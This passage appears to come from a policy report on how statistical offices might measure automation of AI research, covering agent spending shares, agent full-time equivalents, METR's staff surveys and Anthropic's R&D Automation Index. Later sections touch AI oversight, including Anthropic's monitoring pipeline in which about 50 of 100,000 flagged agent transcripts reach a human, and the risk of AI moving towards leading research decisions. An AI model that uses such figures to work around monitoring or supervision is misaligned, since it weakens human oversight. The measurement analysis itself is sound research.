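A company gets an invoice for an agent's work only if it uses somebody else's model. A developer that runs its own model pays for chips, and may use the same chips for experiments and for answering customers' questions. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their computing from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI typically get theirs from parent companies, which also need chips for other business. A survey of Google as a whole would cover the chips, but Google would have to decide how many to assign to AI research, and Epoch AI is unsure how to divide them.

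Under the international rules for national accounts, statisticians record the value of an AI model when a company builds it, but not the research the model does afterwards. The latest edition of the rules, the 2025 System of National Accounts, treats an AI system as a kind of computer software and recommends that statisticians show AI separately within that category. A model that a developer uses for more than a year is therefore an asset, like a machine. Two models that cost the same to build could enter the accounts at the same value, even if one ran thousands of experiments and nobody used the other.

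Existing surveys of AI use don't help much either. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Official Statistics*, a discussion note for a G20 workshop, compares the questions about AI that seven countries and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, ask businesses. Three of the eight ask whether a business developed its AI itself, bought it, or did both, but the answers don't measure how much work the AI does.

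### Buying and renting the same chips

Suppose two developers each spend $500 million a year on research staff. One buys chips for $4 billion and uses them for four years. The other rents the same chips for $1 billion a year. Leaving out electricity, the Frascati rules give these capital shares, meaning compute spending as a percentage of all spending on AI R&D:

| | Buyer's compute spending | Buyer's capital share | Renter's compute spending | Renter's capital share |
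|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $4 billion | 89% | $1 billion | 67% |
| Years 2, 3 and 4 (each) | $0 | 0% | $1 billion | 67% |
| All four years together | $4 billion | 67% | $4 billion | 67% |

The two companies do the same research with the same chips and people, but someone who saw only the buyer's figures might think machines did most of the research in the first year and none in the second.

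Recording depreciation removes most of this distortion, because the buyer then records $1 billion a year, like the renter. The US survey already collects both depreciation and capital purchases, so NCSES could calculate a capital share from depreciation even though it uses purchases for its national totals.

The choice matters most for companies that are growing fast. If a developer buys $500 million, $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion of chips in four successive years, its Frascati figure for the fourth year is $4 billion. Its depreciation that year is about $1.9 billion if it writes the chips off over four years. Depreciation also depends on how long the company expects the chips to last. If the buyer in the table assumed six years instead of four, its annual cost would fall to $667 million and its capital share to 57%.

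A statistical office could avoid this by counting chip-hours and multiplying them by a market rent. Epoch AI does the same calculation in reverse to estimate how many chips a developer has. It measures computing in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. By its estimate, Anthropic was spending on cloud computing at a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024 and paying about $1.95 per chip-hour:

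$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours in a year) ≈ 209,000 chips

If a company owns its chips, a statistics office would estimate its computing spending from the number of chips and what they would cost to rent. The rent is the least certain part, and Epoch AI gives a plausible range of about $1.50 to $2.50. Companies may also get very different amounts of computing for their money. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, but OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic's data centre capacity at the end of that year was about three quarters of its own. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or may have paid less because it uses many of Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips. OpenAI may also have misjudged its competitor's capacity.

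### Capital share and agent spending share

Even a perfectly measured capital share covers all of a developer's research computing, most of which may be unrelated to agents. The agent spending share excludes the chips that train models and run experiments, so its total includes only spending on agents and research staff.

The hypothetical developer below spends its whole research budget on staff and compute. Its staff costs stay the same for two years while its compute spending doubles.

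| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | $500 million | $500 million |
| All research compute | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Part of the compute used by agents | $100 million | $800 million |
| **Capital share** | **80%** | **89%** |
| **Agent spending share** | **17%** | **62%** |

If spending on agents had stayed at $100 million and all the new chips had gone into larger training runs, the capital share would still have risen to 89%, but the agent spending share would have stayed at 17%. If the developer had instead kept its compute spending at $2 billion and moved $700 million of it from experiments to agents, the agent spending share would have risen to 62%, while the capital share would have stayed at 80%. The capital share is therefore a poor sign of automation, although it shows how much a company's research depends on chips.

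The agent spending share is harder to collect because the company has to separate agents from everything else that runs on its chips. It can't count all internal inference, because some of it is used for training. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model being studied learns from huge numbers of practice attempts, each of which is inference. If an agent starts a training run, only the cost of the agent itself counts as agent spending.

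The cost of generating training data is harder to classify. Paying people to write or label examples is a research cost, so when a model produces the examples instead, its cost arguably belongs with the agents. But a developer can generate far more data with a model than it would have bought from people, and the cost could far exceed that of agents that write code or analyse results. It would be best to report spending on generated data on a separate line.

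Staff costs also need a definition. Developers pay many researchers partly in stock, so counting only salaries would make the agents' share of spending look too high. If stock is counted, a jump in the company's stock price could make the agents' share look too low, because the same researchers would cost more.

### Putting a price on a company's own agents

A developer does not buy its own agents, so it has no purchase price to record as their cost. It can instead use the list price, which is what a customer would pay for the same use, or add up what the agents cost to run.

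There is a good case for using the list price. It gives the same result for a developer that uses its own agents as for a company that buys the same service. If chips are scarce, it also roughly matches the revenue the developer gives up by not selling that computing to customers. National accountants normally value what an organisation makes for itself at the market price of similar products, if there is one.

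However, a list price normally includes a profit, part of which may pay for training the model. The developer already reported that training as R&D when it happened, so adding agents to its total R&D at list price would count some of the money twice. For Anthropic, Epoch AI considers gross margins (the part of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) between 40% and 80%. If the invented developer's $800 million is a list-price figure, those margins imply a cost of $160 million to $480 million. Its agent spending share in the second year would then be between 24% and 49%, rather than 62%. A survey could ask developers to include agents in total R&D at running cost and to report their value at list prices separately.

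Whichever price the survey uses, it will change over time. If the price of agent work falls to a quarter and a developer keeps spending $100 million on agents, it gets four times as much work, but its agent spending share does not change. A statistics office would measure the increase by dividing spending by a price index. The invented developer's agent spending rose eightfold, so if prices fell to a quarter over the same period, it bought 32 times as much work. At first-year prices, that work would have cost $3.2 billion, and the agent spending share would be 86%. This share overstates automation, because the company would never have bought so much work at the old price.

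Statistical offices often adjust R&D spending for inflation with a price index for the whole economy, which might rise by 3% in a year when agents became 75% cheaper. An index of chip rents would be better. Epoch AI reports that renting an H100 for a year cost around $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. Adjusting for this fall would show how many chip-hours the agents used, but it would still miss much of the change in the price of agents' work because it wouldn't account for how much they got done in each chip-hour.

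The relevant price is the cost of a completed task. Suppose an old model costs $4 per attempt at a task and succeeds half the time, so each success costs $8 on average. If a new model costs $2 per attempt and always succeeds, the price of a completed task falls by three quarters, although the price of an attempt only halves. To find out what a success costs, an office would need to give each new model the same set of research tasks.

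### Why the share can fall while automation rises

When agents become cheaper, a company buys more of their work. Whether it also spends more on them depends on how easily they can replace staff, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the price of agent work falls by 1% relative to staff costs, a company with an elasticity of 2 uses about 2% more agent work per hour of staff time, and one with an elasticity of 0.5 uses about 0.5% more.

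For a fourfold fall in price, the effect on spending is:

new ratio of agent spending to staff costs = old ratio × 4^(elasticity − 1)

The invented developer starts with $100 million for agents and $500 million for staff. If staff costs stay the same, the results are:

| Elasticity | Agent work | Agent spending | Agent spending share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | $50 million | 9% |
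| 1 | 4 times as much | $100 million | 17% |
| 2 | 16 times as much | $400 million | 44% |

In every row, agents do more of the work than before, but with an elasticity of 0.5 their share of spending falls by almost half, from its earlier 17%.

An elasticity below 1 is plausible if agents need people to choose the questions and check the answers. Extra agent work is then of limited use without more staff time, so when the price of agents falls, the company keeps much of the saving instead of buying more agent work. An elasticity above 1 is plausible if an agent can do a researcher's whole job, because each fall in price then gives the company a reason to use agents instead of people. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing part of researchers' effort and to become the important bottlenecks. If so, much of its staff budget will go to work that agents can't do, however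 cheap they become.

Arithmetic is an extreme example. Research organisations once employed rooms full of people to do calculations by hand. Computers now do practically all of this work, and adding up a column of numbers costs too little to appear in any budget. If agents took over debugging in the same way, the work could be fully automated while its cost almost disappeared. The agents' share of spending could also fall for years while the company needed both agents and researchers, then abruptly start climbing towards 100% once it could do without the researchers.

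### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agent spending. At the start of 2026, its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, OpenAI valued the median researcher's use at more than $600 a day, and use at the 90th percentile at more than $7,000. In its November report, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the heaviest use came to as much as $23,000 a day.

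The median doubled twice in a few months, from $600 to $2,400 a day. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted trend lines whose slope can change at certain dates and found that use was doubling about once a month. This pace can't continue for long, since ten more doublings would take the median to about $2.5 million a day.

Another set of OpenAI figures counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, instead of dollars. OpenAI reports that median output among active users in its research department was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. The growth in dollars is therefore not just due to more expensive models. Output grew 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department, so a company-wide figure would have understated the growth in research. Tokens are an imperfect measure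 of work too, because one model may need many more than another to solve the same problem.

All the dollar figures are at list prices, so they do not show what OpenAI pays to run the agents, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents.

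The median researcher's agent spending share depends heavily on what that person costs the company. The table below assumes two very different annual costs, each spread over 250 working days:

| Assumed staff cost | Agent spending share at $600 a day | Agent spending share at $2,400 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 a year, or $2,000 a day | 23% | 55% |
| $1.5 million a year, or $6,000 a day | 9% | 29% |

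The level of the agents' share is very uncertain, but the share more than doubles under either assumption. This strongly suggests that agents became a much larger part of OpenAI's research budget in the second half of 2026. It is weaker evidence of how much more research they did, since the same spending can buy very different amounts of useful work.

The median also understates the share for the whole organisation, because heavy users account for much of the total. Fortune (2026) noted the more than tenfold gap between typical and heavy users in August. If the top tenth of researchers spent at least $7,000 a day each, they added at least $700 to the average across all researchers. The next four tenths spent at least $600 each and added at least another $240. The average was therefore at least $940 a day and probably much higher. A statistical office should ask for total spending on agents,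 so that it can calculate the share directly, and treat the median as a sign of how widely the use of agents has spread.

### How developers divide their compute

Chan and colleagues propose breaking down compute by purpose, which would separate the compute used for agents from that used for experiments and customers. Anthropic published a first example, for the week of 13–20 July, on 17 September 2026 as one of its three measurements of AI development. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

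The share of Anthropic's research effort that went into safety may differ from 6%, because teams need different mixes of staff and compute. A team that reads through a model's answers needs many people and few chips, while a team that trains large models needs the reverse. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on compute and $200 million on staff for safety, and $940 million on compute and $300 million on staff for other research. Safety then gets 6% of compute spending but 17% of total spending.

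Anthropic's breakdown also includes a figure of about 12%, but press accounts disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes gives it as the share of AI R&D compute that went to AI-driven research and development, but it may instead be safety work's share of the compute within AI-driven research. Even on EconoTimes' reading, 12% would not be the share of spending that went to agents, because the total leaves out staff and AI-driven research could include experiments that agents started as well as running the agents.

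A single week may also be unusual. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model because early evidence suggested that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while other models got 17.2% more. The increase offset about 85% of the drop, so the total barely changed. Figures for total computing would not have shown this shift, and statisticians with data from only that week would have mistaken it for the normal pattern. An annual average with quarterly figures would be more reliable.

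Outsiders can estimate part of this breakdown, and Chan and colleagues recommend it as a good starting point. They cite You (2025) at Epoch AI, who estimated that most of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to R&D, and that only a minority of the R&D compute went to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI also finds that research and training took most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025.

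Such estimates depend on each company's accounting. When customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic pays for the computing and counts all the revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing when customers used its models through Microsoft, and it counted only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI thinks its compute estimates could change by 10% to 25% depending on how these arrangements are treated. That would shift the apparent split between research and serving customers even if neither company changed what it did.

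Outside estimates are least reliable for agents. Analysts can roughly estimate how much computing a company's customers use by comparing its cloud bill with its revenue. But they need the developer's own records to tell which agents were doing research, because an agent that debugs a training script for a researcher runs on the same kinds of chips, and often with the same model, as one that debugs a website for a customer.

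## Staff numbers, working time and staff surveys

Companies already know how many researchers they employ, and R&D surveys already collect this number. But it may not show whether agents are taking over research, because a developer can hire more researchers for years while agents do more and more of the work.

### Why hiring can rise while agents take over

Chan and colleagues treat a falling number of researchers as a sign of automation, because a few people with good agents could do what used to take many. They want companies to report the number and seniority of researchers in each team, leaving out business, marketing and legal staff and those who build products on finished models. But they warn that the number could stay high or rise as long as some of the work still needs people.

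This can happen because automating part of a job makes the rest of it more valuable. If a project takes 1,000 hours of staff time and agents take over 800 of them, a researcher can finish five projects in the time that one used to take. Each researcher is then worth more to the company, which has a reason to hire more of them as long as it has enough promising projects and enough compute. The hypothetical developer below starts with 100 researchers, who each work 2,000 hours a year:

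| Part of each project's hours that agents take over | Staff hours per project | Projects per year | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 50% | 500 | 600 | 150 |
| 80% | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 95% | 50 | 4,000 | 100 |
| 99% | 10 | 5,000 | 25 |

The developer doubles its staff as agents take over 80% of the work. When agents do 95% of the work, it employs exactly as many researchers as it did without any agents, so a statistical office could not distinguish the two situations from headcount alone. Headcount falls below its starting level only at the very end, when compute limits how many more projects the developer can run.

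With other assumptions the peak would come earlier or later, and a company with few ideas worth testing might shrink from the start. Headcounts also change for reasons unrelated to automation, such as funding, the job market, a new strategy or the loss of researchers to a competitor.

The mix of junior and senior staff may be more informative than the total. If agents can do the work of a new graduate but not of an experienced researcher, a developer might hire fewer new graduates and more experienced researchers. Official surveys would count both as researchers and would not show the shift, so a survey of AI research should at least record seniority.

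Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how much researchers' performance varies, since powerful agents could widen the gap between people who use them well and people who don't. They list salaries, compute budgets, code contributions and completed goals as possible measures. None of these is very good, because it is hard to say who deserves credit for a joint result, and a researcher may appear unproductive for a long time before a breakthrough.

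### Counting agents as full-time equivalents

Headcounts leave out AI agents. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents working at once, but a statistical office could not simply add 30,000 to the number of full-time equivalents, because that unit is based on standard working hours, which agents do not have.

If an average of 30,000 agents ran throughout the year, day and night, they would run for about 263 million hours in total, or 131,000 full-time equivalents at 2,000 hours per person. If 30,000 agents ran only during normal working hours, the total would be 30,000 full-time equivalents, and if 30,000 were a brief peak, it would be lower still. The office would also need to know how many of the agents were doing R&D.

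OpenAI similarly converts its agents' running time into workdays by dividing it by eight hours. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the November report gave an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

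An agent-workday is eight hours, so one agent running around the clock supplies three a day. The August figure is therefore equivalent to about one agent running day and night for each researcher at work, and the later figure to about two.

The August figure measures how long agents run, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. As eWeek points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much running time leads to 3.1 times as much scientific output. Fortune, however, described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people work.

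Agents' running time can change without any change in the number of tasks they complete. A researcher can ask ten agents to attempt the same repair and keep the best result, which multiplies the running time by ten but yields only one repair. Running time can also fall when agents improve. If a new model finishes the same tasks in half the time, the number of agent-workdays halves although the agents do just as much. Full-time equivalents have never measured output either, since a brilliant researcher and a mediocre one count the same if both work full time. One could defend the use of running time on the same grounds, but agents are much easier to copy than researchers.

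A more meaningful conversion would need a rate for how much human work an agent replaces:

agent full-time equivalents = agent hours × human hours replaced per agent hour ÷ 2,000

If agents run for 263 million hours, counting each hour as three minutes of human work (a rate of 0.05) gives about 6,600 full-time equivalents. Counting each hour as two hours of human work (a rate of 2) gives about 263,000. No single rate would suit every task, since an agent might draw a chart 50 times faster than a person and fail completely at choosing the next experiment. To set the rate, an office would have to make assumptions about how often agents fail, how much checking they need and how much of their work people would otherwise have done. It would also have to revise the rate for every new model.

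Epoch AI has instead tried starting from the finished work. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to reproduce each change merged into the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing fraction of the days when someone contributed, that person's changes would have taken the engineer more than 24 hours of work, which is more than three ordinary workdays.

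This method leaves out failed attempts, which is a clear advantage over running time. But it covers only code, gives a combined figure for the engineer and the agent, and counts changes that nobody would have made by hand. An office would need to compare the AI models' estimates with the time real engineers take, at least for a sample. Until such a comparison has confirmed a rate, it is better to publish agent hours on their own line than to add them to the full-time equivalents of staff.

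### Where researchers' time goes

Another approach is to look at how agents change the working day of the people who remain. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to recognise what a researcher is doing on screen and sort it into categories. They suggest two groups:

- ordinary research activities, namely writing and debugging code, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, reading papers, designing systems, setting up infrastructure and attending meetings;
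- work with AI, namely instructing coding assistants, reviewing what AI has produced and debugging its behaviour or output.

Companies would report the mean and median percentage of time in each category. Both are useful because they can differ. For example, if one researcher in ten spends the whole day instructing agents and the others never do, the mean is 10% but the median is zero.

Chan and colleagues would regard a shift from the first group to the second as strong evidence of automation. The size of the shift is harder to interpret. In the invented project above, agents took over 60 of 100 staff hours, and people spent 40 hours on their own tasks and 10 on review. Work with AI would therefore make up 20% of the 50 hours in staff time records. If the agents then became reliable enough to need just five hours of review, that share would fall to 11%, even though no less of the work would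 be automated.

A team that had become careless about checking would report the same drop. To tell the two cases apart, a company would also need to know how many mistakes get past its reviewers.

Researchers also do several things at once. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at the same time. A researcher in a meeting while four agents work is arguably doing research and supervising AI in the same minute, but the software would have to assign that minute to one category. It would also not record an idea that comes to a researcher on a walk, and it could not measure how tiring it is to read agents' code all day.

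The greatest practical obstacle is privacy. Software that can distinguish debugging from reading can also detect that an employee is looking for another job. Chan and colleagues offer no solution. A company could reduce the risk by classifying each employee's activities on that person's own computer, deleting the screen images immediately and keeping only weekly totals for groups of, say, 20 people. That would also protect the company, because a detailed breakdown could show competitors what it is working on.

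Asking people how they spend their time is less intrusive but not very accurate. METR asked technical workers in a survey to divide their working time among activities by choosing ranges. The most common fault by far was an impossible total, which METR flagged if even the lower ends of the ranges added up to 150% or more. A form could force the answers to add up to 100%, but they could still be wrong.

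OpenAI has begun to include time in its own measurements, and its November report lists where researchers allocate their time as one of the inputs to research. Its September report gives less direct evidence about the working day. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with faulty experiments noticed fewer people coming in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for technical help, and OpenAI does not know of another human-run channel that the posts moved to.

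Researchers now plausibly take these questions to agents, which would save time for both the people asking and the people who used to answer. OpenAI's figures on what agents do are consistent with this. Between January and August, agents' output grew in every category of research activity, notably in technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the output. These figures cover only agents' activity, so they don't show how researchers divide their hours.

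### Why people misjudge how much AI helps

The cheapest way to measure uplift is to ask staff. Chan and colleagues suggest asking, for each type of task, by what percentage AI speeds people up, how many hours a week it saves them and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. To answer, researchers have to imagine doing their job without AI. They may overestimate how much a new tool helps because it impresses them, then underestimate it once they are used to the tool and expect more. If an agent takes over a task completely, researchers may stop seeing it as part of their job and forget to count the time saved.

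A trial by METR in early 2025 showed how large the error can be. Sixteen experienced open-source developers (programmers who work on publicly available code) did some of their tasks with AI and others without it, chosen at random. AI slowed them down, but they believed it had sped them up. On average, they overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points.

The slowdown finding is out of date, because the AI systems of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The gap between participants' beliefs and the measured results is still important. METR knows of no other study that has collected both survey answers and experimental results on the same quantity from the same people.

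The error may depend partly on what people have to remember. When METR's Becker discussed the trial at an AI Engineer conference in 2025, one participant argued that people are particularly bad at recalling how long a task took, even when their sense of how productive they were agrees with other measurements. Becker was concerned that researchers sometimes propose to estimate the acceleration of R&D just by asking scientists how much faster AI makes them.

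Repeating the trial has become difficult. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer data suggest a material speed-up, but that the method is no longer reliable. Some developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part at all, so the raw data probably understate the gain.

Working with several agents at once causes another problem, because trials that time each task separately understate the gain. Suppose a developer has four tasks that would each take three hours by hand, and starts four agents that all finish after two hours. Each task took two hours instead of three, so timing them separately would show a gain of 1.5 times. But the developer got 12 hours' worth of work done in two hours, a gain of 6 times. Such trials may also become more expensive, because the extra effort of doing the tasks without AI grows as AI improves. METR is exploring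 other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

With trials in trouble, METR turned to a more careful survey. It ran from February to April 2026, and its 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. One question was about speed. The others asked about the value of the respondent's work in three different ways:

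- how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- how many people with the same skills but no AI the team would need to replace the respondent;
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI.

Somebody whose work is worth twice as much with AI should answer "two months" to the question about months, "two people" to the one about replacements, and "one half" to the one about the fraction of value. But METR found that the answers about months and the fraction of value differed meaningfully. It also expected higher answers to the question about replacements than to the one about months, because a group of people loses time coordinating, but this did not clearly happen. The median gain in value is therefore a range, from 1.4x to 2x.

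The higher median for speed, 3x, probably reflects extra work that people do only because AI makes it quick. In METR's example, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a small website, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the speed-up is 3.9 times, although the academic may hardly have needed the website.

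METR also asked about other years, using the same wording. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. METR notes that the 2025 answer is close to the gain of about 32% that developers perceived in its trial at around the same time. This suggests that the survey captured what people believed, but not that they were right, since the same trial measured a slowdown.

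METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR considers several explanations. Its staff know about the trial and may have corrected their estimates, or overcorrected them. They may also do different work, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff corrected their estimates. If so, employees of AI developers who have not thought much about the trial probably overstate their gains.

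Some of the highest answers look doubtful too. Seven respondents reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the questions about value. METR inspected public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others and could not judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive quantity of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or output than in value.

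The sample is another weakness. METR recruited people through GitHub (a website for sharing code), academic directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed responded, compared with 71% for the 2023 US business R&D survey. It paid most participants an average of $200 each. The medians therefore come from an unusual group of volunteers and may be quite different from what a developer's whole research staff would report.

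### The staff survey in Anthropic's risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as part of its argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that people had given poorly calibrated answers to similar questions before.

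The surveys in Anthropic's published documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 participants. If a large company asked 18 randomly chosen researchers whether its model could replace a junior colleague and all of them said no, up to 15% of its researchers might still say yes, at the 95% confidence level. With 130 people, the size of Anthropic's later poll for its Mythos model, that limit would be about 2%.

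Small samples also make results sensitive to individual answers. METR found that Anthropic had summarised one missing response as a negative one. With fewer than 20 respondents, a single answer changes the result by more than 5 percentage points, whereas the same error would hardly matter in a survey of 130 people.

Coarse questions are a problem even in a large survey. If staff can only say whether a model could fully replace a researcher, they might all answer no even as models go from doing a tenth of the work to doing most of it. METR similarly criticized the whole argument for leaving out the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI R&D before automating it completely. Employees might also answer differently if they know that a yes could delay a product.

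METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from this model was very low. It relied on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

### A better question for staff

METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or people who study productivity at the company instead of individual researchers. A survey could ask, "If nobody on your team had been able to use AI last month, how many weeks would the team have needed to produce work of the same value?" If the month had four working weeks, an answer of eight weeks would mean an uplift of 2.

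The wording refers to a particular month, so respondents do not have to average over a period in which their tools changed. They answer with a number, so the results can show gradual change. The survey would still have to explain what counts as AI and what "value" means. METR defines value as whatever the respondent, the team or its leadership would find valuable, which is vague but prevents a website nobody wanted from counting as weeks of research. The survey should also include an option for people who cannot answer, and the company should report how many chose it.

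Surveys can also ask what people would give up for AI tools. METR's median respondent would sacrifice 29% of a salary to keep them for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit goes to the employer. OpenAI asked 101 people a hypothetical question closer to an employer's choice, and the median respondent would trade 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that trade left the team's output unchanged, six people with the agents would do the work of ten without them, an uplift of about 1.7. This estimate still depends on which tools respondents imagined having instead.

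Keeping the survey short would help, because many of METR's participants complained of fatigue. The company should ask the same people the same questions at regular intervals, so that it can compare their predictions with what they later report. Separate results for safety teams and other teams would show whether AI helps one kind of research more than the other.

METR suggests actually taking AI away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month, so that people think harder about what they would give up. A developer could then compare the managers' estimates with what those respondents got done. If the managers' estimates were right, the developer would lose a lot of output, because a person with an uplift of 2 would produce only half as much that month.

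## Rating research tasks by how much AI does

Staff surveys ask people to judge the effect of AI on all of their work at once. Labour economists who study automation usually split a job into tasks, rate how much of each task machines do or could do, and add up the ratings. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, also treats every job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse, for example, has some tasks that AI leaves unchanged, some that it helps with, some that it takes over and some that exist only because of AI.

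To calculate a task share from such ratings, someone has to list the tasks, rate them, decide which level counts as automated and choose the weights. Each of these decisions can change the result a great deal.

### Epoch AI's task list

Economists studying American jobs usually take their lists of tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations. They have used it to estimate how many workers language models might affect and how much AI might add to economic growth. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains why O\*NET is too coarse for AI research. The closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything an AI engineer does. Researchers couldn't use such a list to record that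 agents had learned to repair training scripts but not to choose experiments.

In June 2026 Epoch AI therefore proposed its own list of more than 60 tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category "Run", for example, has three parts: monitoring training runs and tests, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the service that customers use reliable. Each part contains several specific tasks. Serving customers is not R&D under the Frascati Manual, so a statistical office would have to remove the third part or report it separately.

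Epoch AI split a task whenever AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It made especially fine distinctions among tasks that need research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method, because experts disagree about how soon AI will manage them. It considered sorting the tasks by stage of model building, but the same task, such as writing code for experiments, would have appeared under several stages.

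Epoch AI gave each task an automation level from 0 to 5:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up | The same work as before, in the same way |
| 2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3 (collaborates) | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
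| 4 (leads) | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 (autonomous) | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and suggests that developers could find better ones, for example with internal tests. It compiled its list of tasks from published research and brainstorming, so the list may omit some tasks or describe others wrongly. It has asked AI researchers for corrections.

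A more basic limit is that the list describes how people do research. People write memos to summarise their results for colleagues, but AI systems might share results in some other way. The memo task would then never reach level 5, even in a laboratory with no human researchers. Epoch AI also accepts that future AI systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, and a list based on human work would miss that progress completely.

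### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic had a developer's internal records, which Epoch AI lacked. On 17 September 2026 it published the compute breakdown described above and an R&D Automation Index that uses Epoch AI's scale. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the leading developers to slow down together. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that one of the risks Anthropic wanted to track was that AI might move from collaborating with people to leading the work and making more of the important decisions.

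Anthropic built the index in five steps:

1. It took a sample of staff and searched their work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 for tasks that contributed to developing models. This produced about 15,000 tasks.
2. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that 378 of these are the most detailed kind, and the rest are broader headings.
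3. It froze the list, so that later rounds would rate the same tasks.
4. A Claude agent investigated how staff carried out each task and how much AI contributed.
5. A separate Claude model, acting as a judge, used this evidence to assign an automation level.

Epoch AI's list and Anthropic's probably have different gaps. People who brainstorm a list of tasks will probably include "deciding what to work on next", but they may forget a dull task that takes a day every week. Work records will include the dull task, but they may show little of a decision that two people made in conversation.

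In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work was at level 4 or above, up from less than 1% in February. None was at level 5, so all of the 26% was at level 4. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so between 64% and 74% was at level 3.

In these results, AI does none of Anthropic's research if only full autonomy counts, 26% if AI has to lead, and more than 90% if doing large chunks under close direction is enough. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) keeps Anthropic's verb "leads" in its headline. This is safer than writing that Claude "does" 26%, because a person still supervises and approves the work at level 4, and Claude also does much of the work at level 3.

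The levels also depend on company rules. If a developer requires a person to approve every result, its tasks will stay at level 4 or below, even if the approval becomes a formality. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) notes that the index shows how people and AI divided the work, but not whether AI is as good at research as people are. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down, although its models would be no less capable.

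The levels also do not measure how closely people supervise the AI. An engineer who reads every line of an agent's code and one who glances at a summary could both be supervising a level 4 task. Anthropic published separate figures on its safety monitoring, which checks for dangerous behaviour rather than poor research. Automated systems flagged about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly 50 of these reached a human reviewer.

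### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

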